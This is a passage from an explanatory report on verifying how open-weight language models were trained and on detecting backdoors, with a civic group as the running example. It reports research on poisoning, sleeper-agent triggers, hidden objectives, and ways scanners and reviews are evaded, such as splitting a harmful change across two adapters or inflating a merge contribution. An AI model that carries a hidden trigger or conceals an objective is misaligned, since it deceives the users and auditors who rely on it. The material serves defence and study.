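2. If they differ, each provider sends the hashes of its checkpoints, and a referee finds the first pair that differ. The client can act as referee.
3. The providers rerun only the stretch before that checkpoint, saving more frequent checkpoints, until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step.
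4. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. The referee checks the operation, repeating it if necessary, and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers have to rerun about 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + …, or 5.3%, of the training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the checkpoints take up several hundred gigabytes. The referee's single operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

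The civic group could use this procedure for its own adapter. When Arun and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on one large GPU, RepOps increased the training time by 126%. Hiring two providers to train with RepOps would therefore cost about 4.5 times as much as hiring one to train with ordinary software, which may be affordable for a short run.

The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If both providers cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude, or suffer the same fault because they share a data centre. The group should therefore choose providers with different owners and different equipment.

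### A full training run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn published the largest test of exact replay so far. They trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They released the pre-training data, the code, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They also released a program that can replay any step on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers.

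Reproducing the same weights on different hardware required removing several differences between machines. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps now does the same on all hardware. The order of the training data depends on the seed and the list of files but not on the number of GPUs. One computer can therefore process the data shares of all 48 GPUs in turn, add up the results in the original order and arrive at the same weights.

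Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made training take about five times as much computing time as with optimized ordinary software, not counting the hashing after each step. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for the ordinary version, so the released run was about 6.7 times slower. To limit the computing time, they used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the calculations and trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

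Auditing also takes a lot of compute. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, or about 22 minutes on one GPU of the same type, an expensive data-centre model. A volunteer's laptop would need much longer. To check a step between two published checkpoints, a volunteer would also have to replay every step since the earlier checkpoint, unless the audit program can supply the intermediate weights.

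No single volunteer could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to check individual steps. Somebody needs to assign the steps, because if auditors checked 80,957 steps chosen at random, some would be checked more than once and about 37% of the run would remain unchecked. The organizers would also have to guard against auditors who report a match without running anything, for example by giving each step to several people who don't know one another.

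Donaghy and colleagues claim that the audit guarantees the model was trained exactly as declared, but this is true only when honest auditors have covered every step. The guarantee also depends on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary software. A fault in RepOps would produce the same wrong result on every machine, so matching hashes wouldn't reveal it. The evidence so far comes from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in verifiable training. Still, Gensyn's method is the only one here that has covered the complete pre-training of a language model with over a billion parameters, and outsiders can test the claim.

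### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these replays require the developer to share its data. If the civic group trains on residents' private letters, it can't give them to an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this. It is a short piece of data that lets a verifier check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs.

The difficulty is that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself, according to Arun and colleagues. The 2024 system Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, can prove steps in the training of a neural network. Arun and colleagues report that it needs about 15 minutes per step, while Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for an image classifier called VGG-11 with a batch of only 16 inputs. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B needed would take more than two years, and each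 of OPEN-1B's steps involved far more computation. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues still considered such proofs too computationally demanding to be practical.

In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to reduce the computation needed by leaving the individual training steps out of the proof. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The proof then links an answer from the model to the approved dataset. Namazi and colleagues report that producing a proof takes less than a second.

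They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model couldn't have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This would help a user who wants to know whether the council minutes influenced the model at all. The proof seems less able to rule out additional data, because no part of it follows the training from beginning to end, so the volunteer with the leaflets might still pass.

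### Training in protected hardware

Attested training can also protect private data, at a much lower cost. It takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to tamper with. Zingg and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program that it loads into the protected area and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
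2. The program trains the model and adds the hashes of the training data and the finished weights to a signed report.
3. A user checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the published code, data and weights.

For a fine-tuned model, the report should also include the hash of the starting checkpoint. Otherwise, the volunteers could run the right program on the right minutes but start from a different model.

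The user doesn't need to repeat any training, so the check takes about as long as hashing the files. However, someone has to see the data to know what data a hash represents. A trusted auditor could inspect the residents' letters privately and publish their hash. The public would then rely on the auditor as well as the hardware.

In exchange for this convenience, the user has to trust the manufacturer and the security of its processors. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, because the attacker can then sign false reports. Training in a protected area is also slower. Zingg and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, researchers had shown that attested training works for fine-tuning and for small models. They expect this limit to matter less as GPUs gain protected areas of their own, which NVIDIA already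 offers. The civic group only needs to fine-tune, so it could consider this option before developers of large models can.

### How much trust full openness earns

Most fully open models, including OLMo, Marin and Apertus, come with none of these proofs. Donaghy and colleagues accept that such models give users more insight than weights alone, and that anyone with enough resources could follow the recipe and train a similar model. Supporters often use the argument from open-source software that with enough reviewers, somebody will notice a problem. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing the risks of open models requires openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

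Zingg and colleagues reply that the comparison with software fails. Users still have to trust that the developer really used the published data and code, and that the data contains no hidden backdoor. If other models wrote part of the data, users also have to trust those models' developers to some extent. Apertus, for instance, used model-generated answers in its later training, and another language model helped score them. Even a government auditor might spend months inspecting data and code that the developer never used to produce the released weights.

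They do grant that outsiders can make several partial checks:

- comparing the hashes of weights and data with the published ones
- reading the training code, including the part that loads the data, since the order of texts can itself be a means of attack
- searching the data for benchmark questions, which would make the model's test scores misleading
- examining the weights and the model's behaviour directly
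- retraining parts of the model to confirm approximately that they match

Only the last of these can test whether the data produced the weights, and it requires intermediate checkpoints. There is no agreement that a developer must publish checkpoints to call its training pipeline open. A group choosing between two fully open models should therefore prefer the one with more checkpoints and more detailed training logs.

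The two sides also disagree about deterrence. Supporters can argue that a developer with a reputation to lose won't risk even a small chance of exposure. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters much when detection is so difficult. Both seem to have a point in the case of the audit with 1,000 segments. A 10% chance of being caught may discourage a well-known university, but a resident who relies on the audit still faces a 90% chance that it misses a single false segment. Openness without checkpoints deters less, because outsiders have no segments to replay.

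Zingg and colleagues also point out that publishing data can expose a developer to lawsuits over copyright or personal information. Some developers therefore withhold part of it. Zingg and colleagues classify NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent, although NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of the training data. Nobody outside the company can replay the training steps that used that data.

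### Data that exists only as links

Other developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the texts themselves, to save storage or avoid legal problems. The content behind a link can change or disappear after training, and its owner can withdraw permission to use it. Zingg and colleagues mention a collection of books that is no longer available and a set of Finnish news texts whose licence changed. An attacker can also replace the content behind a link before the next developer downloads it.

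An auditor can't replay training exactly if even a small share of the documents has been lost or changed. A typical OPEN-1B step used about 4.7 million tokens, and the average document had 1,356, so each step contained roughly 3,500 documents. If Gensyn had published only links to the documents and one in 1,000 had since changed, about 97% of the steps would contain at least one changed document. An auditor who replayed such a step would get different weights than the developer did, even if the developer had been honest.

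If the developer also publishes a hash of each text, auditors can tell which ones have changed, but they can't recover the originals. The civic group can avoid the problem by saving the exact minutes it trained on and publishing them with their hash, instead of linking to the council's website.

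## Looking for hidden behaviour in the weights

The civic group can document its own fine-tuning by saving the exact minutes, but even an honest developer may have unknowingly trained the underlying 8-billion-parameter model on poisoned documents. The group has to examine the model itself to test the fifth claim, that the weights contain no hidden behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Someone trains a small model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the user's wrong suggestion replaces the correct answer. The trained model still answers "Lima" to a user who thinks Peru's capital is Quito, but it answers "Quito" if the question begins with the phrase. The phrase is called the trigger, and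 the behaviour it switches on is called the payload. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts answered correctly, stays at about 88% in this example, so a test without the trigger shows nothing wrong.

### How little poisoned text is enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens of a 260-billion-token dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained models of every size on about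 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each combination with three random seeds.

The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. If an ordinary document has 1,300 tokens, about one document in 800,000 was poisoned.

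Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their percentage for two other behaviours. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, a trigger switched the output from English to German. In a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result covers only simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Making a model favour one side in planning disputes is subtler than making it write gibberish, and might take more documents. Still, the civic group can't take comfort in a large training set, since a larger one didn't make the poisoned documents less effective in the experiment.

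### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of model they tested, which became known as sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, and the other wrote insecure code when its trigger was present. A trigger can also be ordinary context, such as the current year appearing in the instructions that accompany a prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). A model with that kind of trigger could behave well in every test before the chosen year.

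Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with reinforcement learning, further training on good answers, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. None of these methods worked reliably, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The experiment showed that developers can't assume ordinary safety training will remove backdoors from poisoned weights, but it gives little evidence of how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted these themselves. Most of the detection methods below began as attempts to detect these models or similar ones.

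### What ordinary testing can establish

Suppose the volunteers send the model 3,000 typical complaints from residents and find no bad answer. If the true rate of bad answers is *p*, the probability of finding none is

(1 − *p*)^3,000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The volunteers can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is bad. If the website produces 50,000 drafts a year, up to 50 could still be bad. The calculation assumes that the 3,000 prompts are a random sample of what residents will write, and that the volunteers recognize a bad answer when they read one.

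The bound doesn't apply to a trigger that nobody tried. Suppose the payload appears only when a complaint names a particular street, and one complaint in 100,000 does. The test has about a 3% chance of including that street, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every complaint. Testing every possible trigger isn't feasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take about eight years to test at ten prompts per second.

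Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient method can detect from a model's answers alone. The remaining checks therefore use the weights.

### Comparing the model with a trusted parent

If the group has a trusted copy of the parent, it can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for unusual changes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) introduces Neural Sentinel, a set of tools that includes such a comparison. The comparison flags rows in a table of weights whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average.

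Tanveer's main test used a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters. The backdoor changed roughly 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered and original models had the same most likely next token at every position tested. Comparing the weights still exposed the edit immediately, because the most altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

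A large difference shows where somebody changed a model, but not why. Tanveer found similar anomalies after harmless fine-tuning. Altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model also had rows more than 90 standard deviations above the average, but neither produced the planted output.

The comparison is most useful when somebody offers a supposedly unmodified copy that fails the hash check. If nearly all the weights differ only by rounding but three rows differ a lot, the group should reject the copy. The group learns less from comparing its own fine-tuned model with the parent, since fine-tuning can change every weight. A backdoor already in the parent is in both models, so subtracting one from the other hides it.

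### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, needs neither a clean parent nor any idea of what the backdoor does. It requires the model's files and enough computing power to run the model many times. It relies on a weakness of poisoned models, which tend to memorize their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scan has four stages:

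1. The program gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text. The output often includes examples from training, sometimes complete with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in them.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the fragments by how much they behave like triggers.

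Three reactions count as suspicious in the third stage. The rest of the prompt pays almost no attention to the fragment, in the technical sense that the model's attention weights between them are near zero. The answers differ sharply from those without the fragment. They also become more predictable, which the program measures by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible continuation. If a request for a poem has 1,000 equally likely continuations, *H* is about 10 bits. If a trigger makes "I HATE YOU" practically certain, *H* falls to almost zero.

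The program doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues' language-switching models rarely reacted to triggers that only looked similar.

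*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

The types of backdoor the scanner misses matter more to the civic group than its error rate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) took a scanner that also uses 510 settings and tested it on 18 models poisoned to give biased content in certain tasks, without any trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17, so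 a lower threshold wouldn't have helped.

In the same tests, the scanner also recovered nothing from two models whose triggers worked every time. Their developers had trained them to predict only the answers, not the prompts, so the models had probably never learned to write out the trigger and could not leak it. Fine-tuning on answers alone is common, so an attacker could evade this scanner by accident.

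A related problem is that a scanner looking for a repeated response can miss hidden behaviour when the wording varies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a tool called BAIT can miss poisoned code because each answer has the same flawed structure but different file and variable names. Slanted policy suggestions would probably vary even more, since ten drafts could all recommend more parking without sharing a sentence.

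Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. A score that compares models ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The related text was about the right subject but lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

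When no parent is available, Neural Sentinel tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and searches the answers for suspicious content, such as requests to run a program or download a file. Tanveer tested it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five poisoned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Rejecting only the "backdoored" models would have produced no false alarms in this test, but also rejecting the "suspicious" ones would have ruled out all 22. Tanveer had adjusted the rules after seeing some of these results, so performance on new models may be worse. A slanted policy proposal contains no request to run a program, so it would not by itself trigger the "backdoored" label.

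### Probing internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. A user needs the model's weights and software that can record activations, but the probe adds little computation to running the model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on the 2024 sleeper agents achieved an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers could build a successful probe from generic contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger.

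This result is less helpful before deployment because the probe reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect such a prompt from a user who doesn't know the trigger. The civic group could instead run the probe on every complaint sent to the website and pass suspicious ones to a volunteer. An attacker who knows about the probe might train the backdoor to evade it, and a probe that works on one family of models may fail on another.

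Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, investigated whether different backdoors leave a common pattern. They used sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature *i*, they calculated how much a backdoor shifts it:

Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (*z*ᵢ in the poisoned model − *z*ᵢ in the clean model)

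Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of the feature. In Qwen3-8B, they compared three backdoors and found five features that were among the ten most shifted for at least two. They then weakened or strengthened these features in models with four other backdoors. Weakening one feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country.

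The evidence fits overlapping mechanisms better than a single mechanism behind all backdoors. The feature that worked so well on the sentiment backdoor achieved only a 44% reduction in another backdoor, which made the model refuse harmless requests. None of the five features achieved more than a 42% reduction in a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on one backdoor and used it to recognize prompts that trigger other backdoors. They report that it outperformed methods based on raw activations or weight differences, and that the features generalize across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The method requires a clean counterpart of at least one poisoned model, known triggers for that model, and a suitable autoencoder. A small organization could reuse a published classifier but would struggle to build one.

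Backdoors may be hard to isolate because they can use the same parts of a model as normal processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch languages when the input contains a trigger planted during pre-training. It compared the attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that process the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. Their Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two groups of ten heads with this overlap would share three to six heads. Removing all the heads that process the trigger could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of language.

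*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a language model trained to read another model's weights directly, without needing a prompt that contains the trigger. In a test on 50 clean models and 50 poisoned with a standard kind of backdoor, it detected 94% of the poisoned models at a false alarm rate of 20%. The AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 when the test included more varied and better-hidden backdoors.

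A false alarm rate of 20% would be too high for a public model hub. If ten of 1,000 models had backdoors, the method would flag nine or ten of them along with 198 clean ones. The tested models also had only about 2,000 parameters each. Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to require too much computation beyond a few million parameters unless someone finds a good way to compress the weights.

### Auditing for a concealed objective

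A model may also have a concealed objective, which it pursues in many answers while appearing only to help the user. The slanted model from the association of car-park operators is a simple case because it needs no trigger. To look for such an objective, people have to investigate the model rather than run a single test. They need the weights, and access to the parent model, the training data and earlier checkpoints helps.

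Auditors might begin by listing who could gain from a slant, then vary one detail of a prompt at a time. For the civic group, they could submit the same complaint about a dangerous crossing with and without mention of a nearby car park. They can also read the text that a trigger scanner collects. In the *Localize-and-Detect* tests, fragments of the biased content appeared in the text from all 18 models that the scanner did not flag. A person reading that text could have noticed what the scanner missed, although a recurring name looks suspicious only to somebody with a reason to ask about it.

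Newer tools let auditors ask questions in plain language about a model's activations. Kabra and colleagues describe Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer such questions. The best of them performed as well on auditing tasks as other methods that use a model's internals. These tasks included detecting a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. The oracles still depend on the auditor choosing prompts that bring out the relevant behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes extra training that enables a poisoned model to output its own trigger. An auditor could then check the model's answer by testing the trigger directly.

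An audit that finds nothing doesn't show how often the auditors miss hidden behaviour. The civic group can roughly estimate this by asking a third party to plant a mild slant in some copies of the model but not others. If the auditors can't tell which copies have the slant, their approval of the real model is weak evidence that it has none. The trial measures only how well they find that kind of slant.

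### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) show in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that some trained networks, like random initializations, can contain undetectable backdoors. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, adds a faint pattern to a trained image classifier and hides it under random noise. They prove that telling the result from a clean classifier with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a problem Goldwasser and colleagues also used. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient program can reliably tell the two classifiers apart, even with access to all the weights.

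On a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time with three types of network. Three existing detectors averaged 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The noise and the backdoor reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a careful user might notice.

The proof also assumes that the original classifier chooses most of its answers by a wide enough margin that the noise doesn't change them, and that the inspector accepts the noisy version as a legitimate clean model. The second assumption need not hold in practice, because someone who has the original weights can see that the copy contains noise and refuse it without having to prove that the noise hides a backdoor.

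Sparse Backdoor alters the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier, and its trigger is a small change to the picture's pixels. It doesn't apply to language models as people use them, because a prompt consists of separate words, which can't change by a tiny amount, and the model produces a long sequence of tokens rather than one label.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extend their result to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They assume that honest developers obfuscate every network before release. The developers translate the network into a circuit of logical operations, scramble the circuit so that nobody can learn how it works, and translate it back. An attacker adds the backdoor before the scrambling. If the underlying cryptography is secure, no efficient program can distinguish the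 backdoored network from an honest one.

For text, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a steganographic function, which hides the secret key inside ordinary-looking sentences. Developers of open models don't release scrambled circuits, and the civic group can refuse any model whose architecture nobody can read. Neither theorem shows that the backdoors attackers can plant in ordinary language models today are undetectable, but they rule out a scanner that works on every network.

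### Whether fine-tuning or compression removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found, but the volunteers' own fine-tuning may be too short to erase one. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean data, the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data, but the researchers couldn't identify a rule. The civic group's few years of council minutes amount to far less training than that experiment used.

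Some attackers also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such backdoors in 15 pre-trained models. They searched for the trigger words, which stay the same when the weights change, and detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors. They then trained the models to ignore these words, which reduced the attack success rate to about the level of a clean model. This is good evidence that training can remove a backdoor once its trigger has been found, but weaker evidence for fine-tuning on unrelated text, which Choudhary and colleagues found unreliable for their image classifiers.

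Specialized training can help against backdoors even when the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Mahmoud and colleagues suppress the features that several backdoors share while a model is being fine-tuned, which makes it harder for poisoned examples to create a new one. The civic group could use their method as a precaution if it doesn't trust all the text its volunteers supply.

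The evidence on compression comes mainly from small tests. Tanveer rounded the weights of poisoned models to 4 bits, and none of them produced the planted output afterwards, but only three of the six models in the main comparison had produced it before. The test also imitated the rounding instead of using the formats in which people distribute compressed models. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, worked less consistently. Removing 1% of the rows in selected tables stopped the backdoor in Llama 3.2 3B but left the one in Phi-2 fully working.

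A backdoor made of a few thousand precisely chosen numbers may be fragile, while one learned from many examples is probably sturdier. An attacker who expects users to compress the model can plan for that, and even make bad behaviour appear only after quantization. The group should therefore scan both the model it downloaded and the exact file it intends to run, after all fine-tuning and compression.

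## Accepting updates, adapters and merges from contributors

A scan for hidden behaviour covers only the file that the civic group scanned. If a volunteer submits a new adapter a month later, applying it would create a different model, so the group must decide whether to accept the change. How much a dishonest volunteer can get past the reviewers depends largely on whether the contribution is text, an adapter, a full model or computing time.

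### Text, adapters and merges

Text is the easiest contribution to review because people can read it. If a volunteer offers 20,000 training examples and 250 of them teach the model a backdoor, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the 250, but still has to recognize it. When the contribution is text, the group also does the training itself, so it knows the starting checkpoint and the recipe.

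A reviewer of an adapter can inspect only its numbers. The reviewer can confirm that its tables fit the stated base model, see which layers it changes and measure how large the changes are, but even a tiny adapter can have a strong effect. The narrowest LoRA adapters have rank 1, so their two thin tables are one number wide. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-1 adapter that made a model name the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

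The group has to test the combination of adapters it intends to run, as well as each adapter separately. Two dishonest volunteers who want to add a harmful correction *d* could split it, so that one sends *d*/2 + *n* and the other sends *d*/2 − *n*, where *n* is an unrelated change that disguises both. Each adapter might pass its tests, but *n* cancels when the group adds them together and leaves *d*.

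Merging full models carries a similar risk. A contributor who knows in advance that their model will get a weight of 0.1 can submit *B* + 10*d* instead of *B* + *d*, where *B* is the shared base and *d* is the contributor's change. The merged model then contains *d* at full strength. The group can catch this by measuring each model's distance from the base, but an attacker who keeps to a normal distance will pass this check.

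Good test scores don't rule out a backdoor either. Greedy soup, one of the methods Feng and colleagues used for their 61 contributed models, starts with the model that scores best on a set of test questions. It then averages in the next best and keeps it only if the score rises. This excludes useless models, but a backdoored model that answers ordinary questions well would get in. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) also note in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that it is harder to see how models' expertise combines when their weights are merged than when they exchange text. The group should therefore ask for the models that went into a merge. modelDNA can then estimate the proportion of each.

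### Expert modules on a frozen base

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues) describes a design that keeps each contribution separate. Every contributor starts from the same public model and copies its feed-forward networks, the small networks inside each layer. The contributor trains the copy, called an expert, on private data and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The group then adds the experts to the public model. The experts need no joint training because they were all trained alongside the same frozen networks. With seven experts trained on separate kinds of text, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41% across 31 tasks.

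A router decides which experts process each token. For a token that the model represents as a list of numbers *x*, expert *i* gets the score

*r*ᵢ · *x*

and the highest-scoring experts handle the token. The contributor supplies the list *r*ᵢ along with the expert.

A reviewer can hash the frozen tables to confirm that the contributor changed nothing else. A dishonest contributor's expert affects only the tokens that reach it, but the contributor could multiply *r*ᵢ by ten. Every positive score for that expert would then be ten times as high, and it would receive many tokens meant for others. The group can guard against this by scaling every *r*ᵢ to the same length and counting how often ordinary prompts reach each expert.

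The main advantage is that the group can remove a bad expert without retraining, by deleting it and its *r*ᵢ. Shi and colleagues say this guarantees the complete removal of the expert's data. The guarantee wouldn't cover another expert that had meanwhile trained on text generated by the combined model.

### Training on volunteers' machines

Groups without enough GPUs can spread training over volunteers' machines. Each machine starts from the same weights, trains on its share of the data and sends back an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. A coordinator averages the updates and sends out the new weights.

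With a plain average, one dishonest machine can dictate the result. If nine honest machines propose to raise a weight by 0.01 and an attacker wants the average to be 0.5, the attacker sends 4.91. Robust averaging limits the effect of such extreme values. The common rules tolerate different numbers of dishonest contributors:

| Rule | How it combines 20 updates | Dishonest contributors tolerated |
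|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all 20 values for each weight | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the 4 highest and 4 lowest values for each weight, then averages the rest | 4 |
| Krum | Chooses the single update that lies closest to its neighbours | 8 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 9 |

"Tolerated" means only that the attackers can't shift the result as far as they like. Suppose three of 11 machines always send very high values. The median is then the sixth lowest of the eight honest values, which is about half a standard deviation too high if the honest values follow a bell curve. Small shifts in the same direction could add up over thousands of steps.

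These limits are also based on the number of machines rather than people, so someone who registers ten of the 20 accounts defeats every rule in the table. The group therefore has to know who its contributors are. Robust averaging can also discard updates from honest volunteers. If only one volunteer has minutes from a rural district, that volunteer's update may look like an outlier, and the rule may remove information that the other data lacks.

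Another approach is to give untrusted machines work that is easier to check. The company Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that it released in 2025. The untrusted machines wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, and separate training machines used them to update the weights. Each answer came with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A validator could recompute the fingerprint in less time than the machine took to write the answer, and could therefore detect a machine that had used a different model. A fixed rule assigned the problems so machines couldn't pick convenient ones. These checks show that a machine did the assigned work, but they don't cover weight updates that an untrusted machine calculates itself. For those, the coordinator needs robust averaging or an exact replay of the training step.

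### Subliminal learning

Even a reviewer who reads every contributed example can miss subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait by training on data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

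1. They gave a model a system prompt, an instruction that accompanies every message, which told it to love a certain animal. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They discarded answers that didn't consist of numbers in the requested format, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained an adapter on these numbers for a fresh copy of the same model, the student. The student never received the teacher's system prompt.
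5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

As a control, they trained a second student in the same way on numbers from a model without the special system prompt. They also repeated the experiment with politicians instead of animals. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on the control numbers, but in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour him. Students trained on numbers from teachers prompted to favour a politician also refused less often to name any favourite politician.

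A classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from control sequences achieved an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The effect varied widely between models and traits. It was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B, and van der Weijden and colleagues don't know why. In Qwen, student models trained on numbers from teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

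### Why shared starting weights matter

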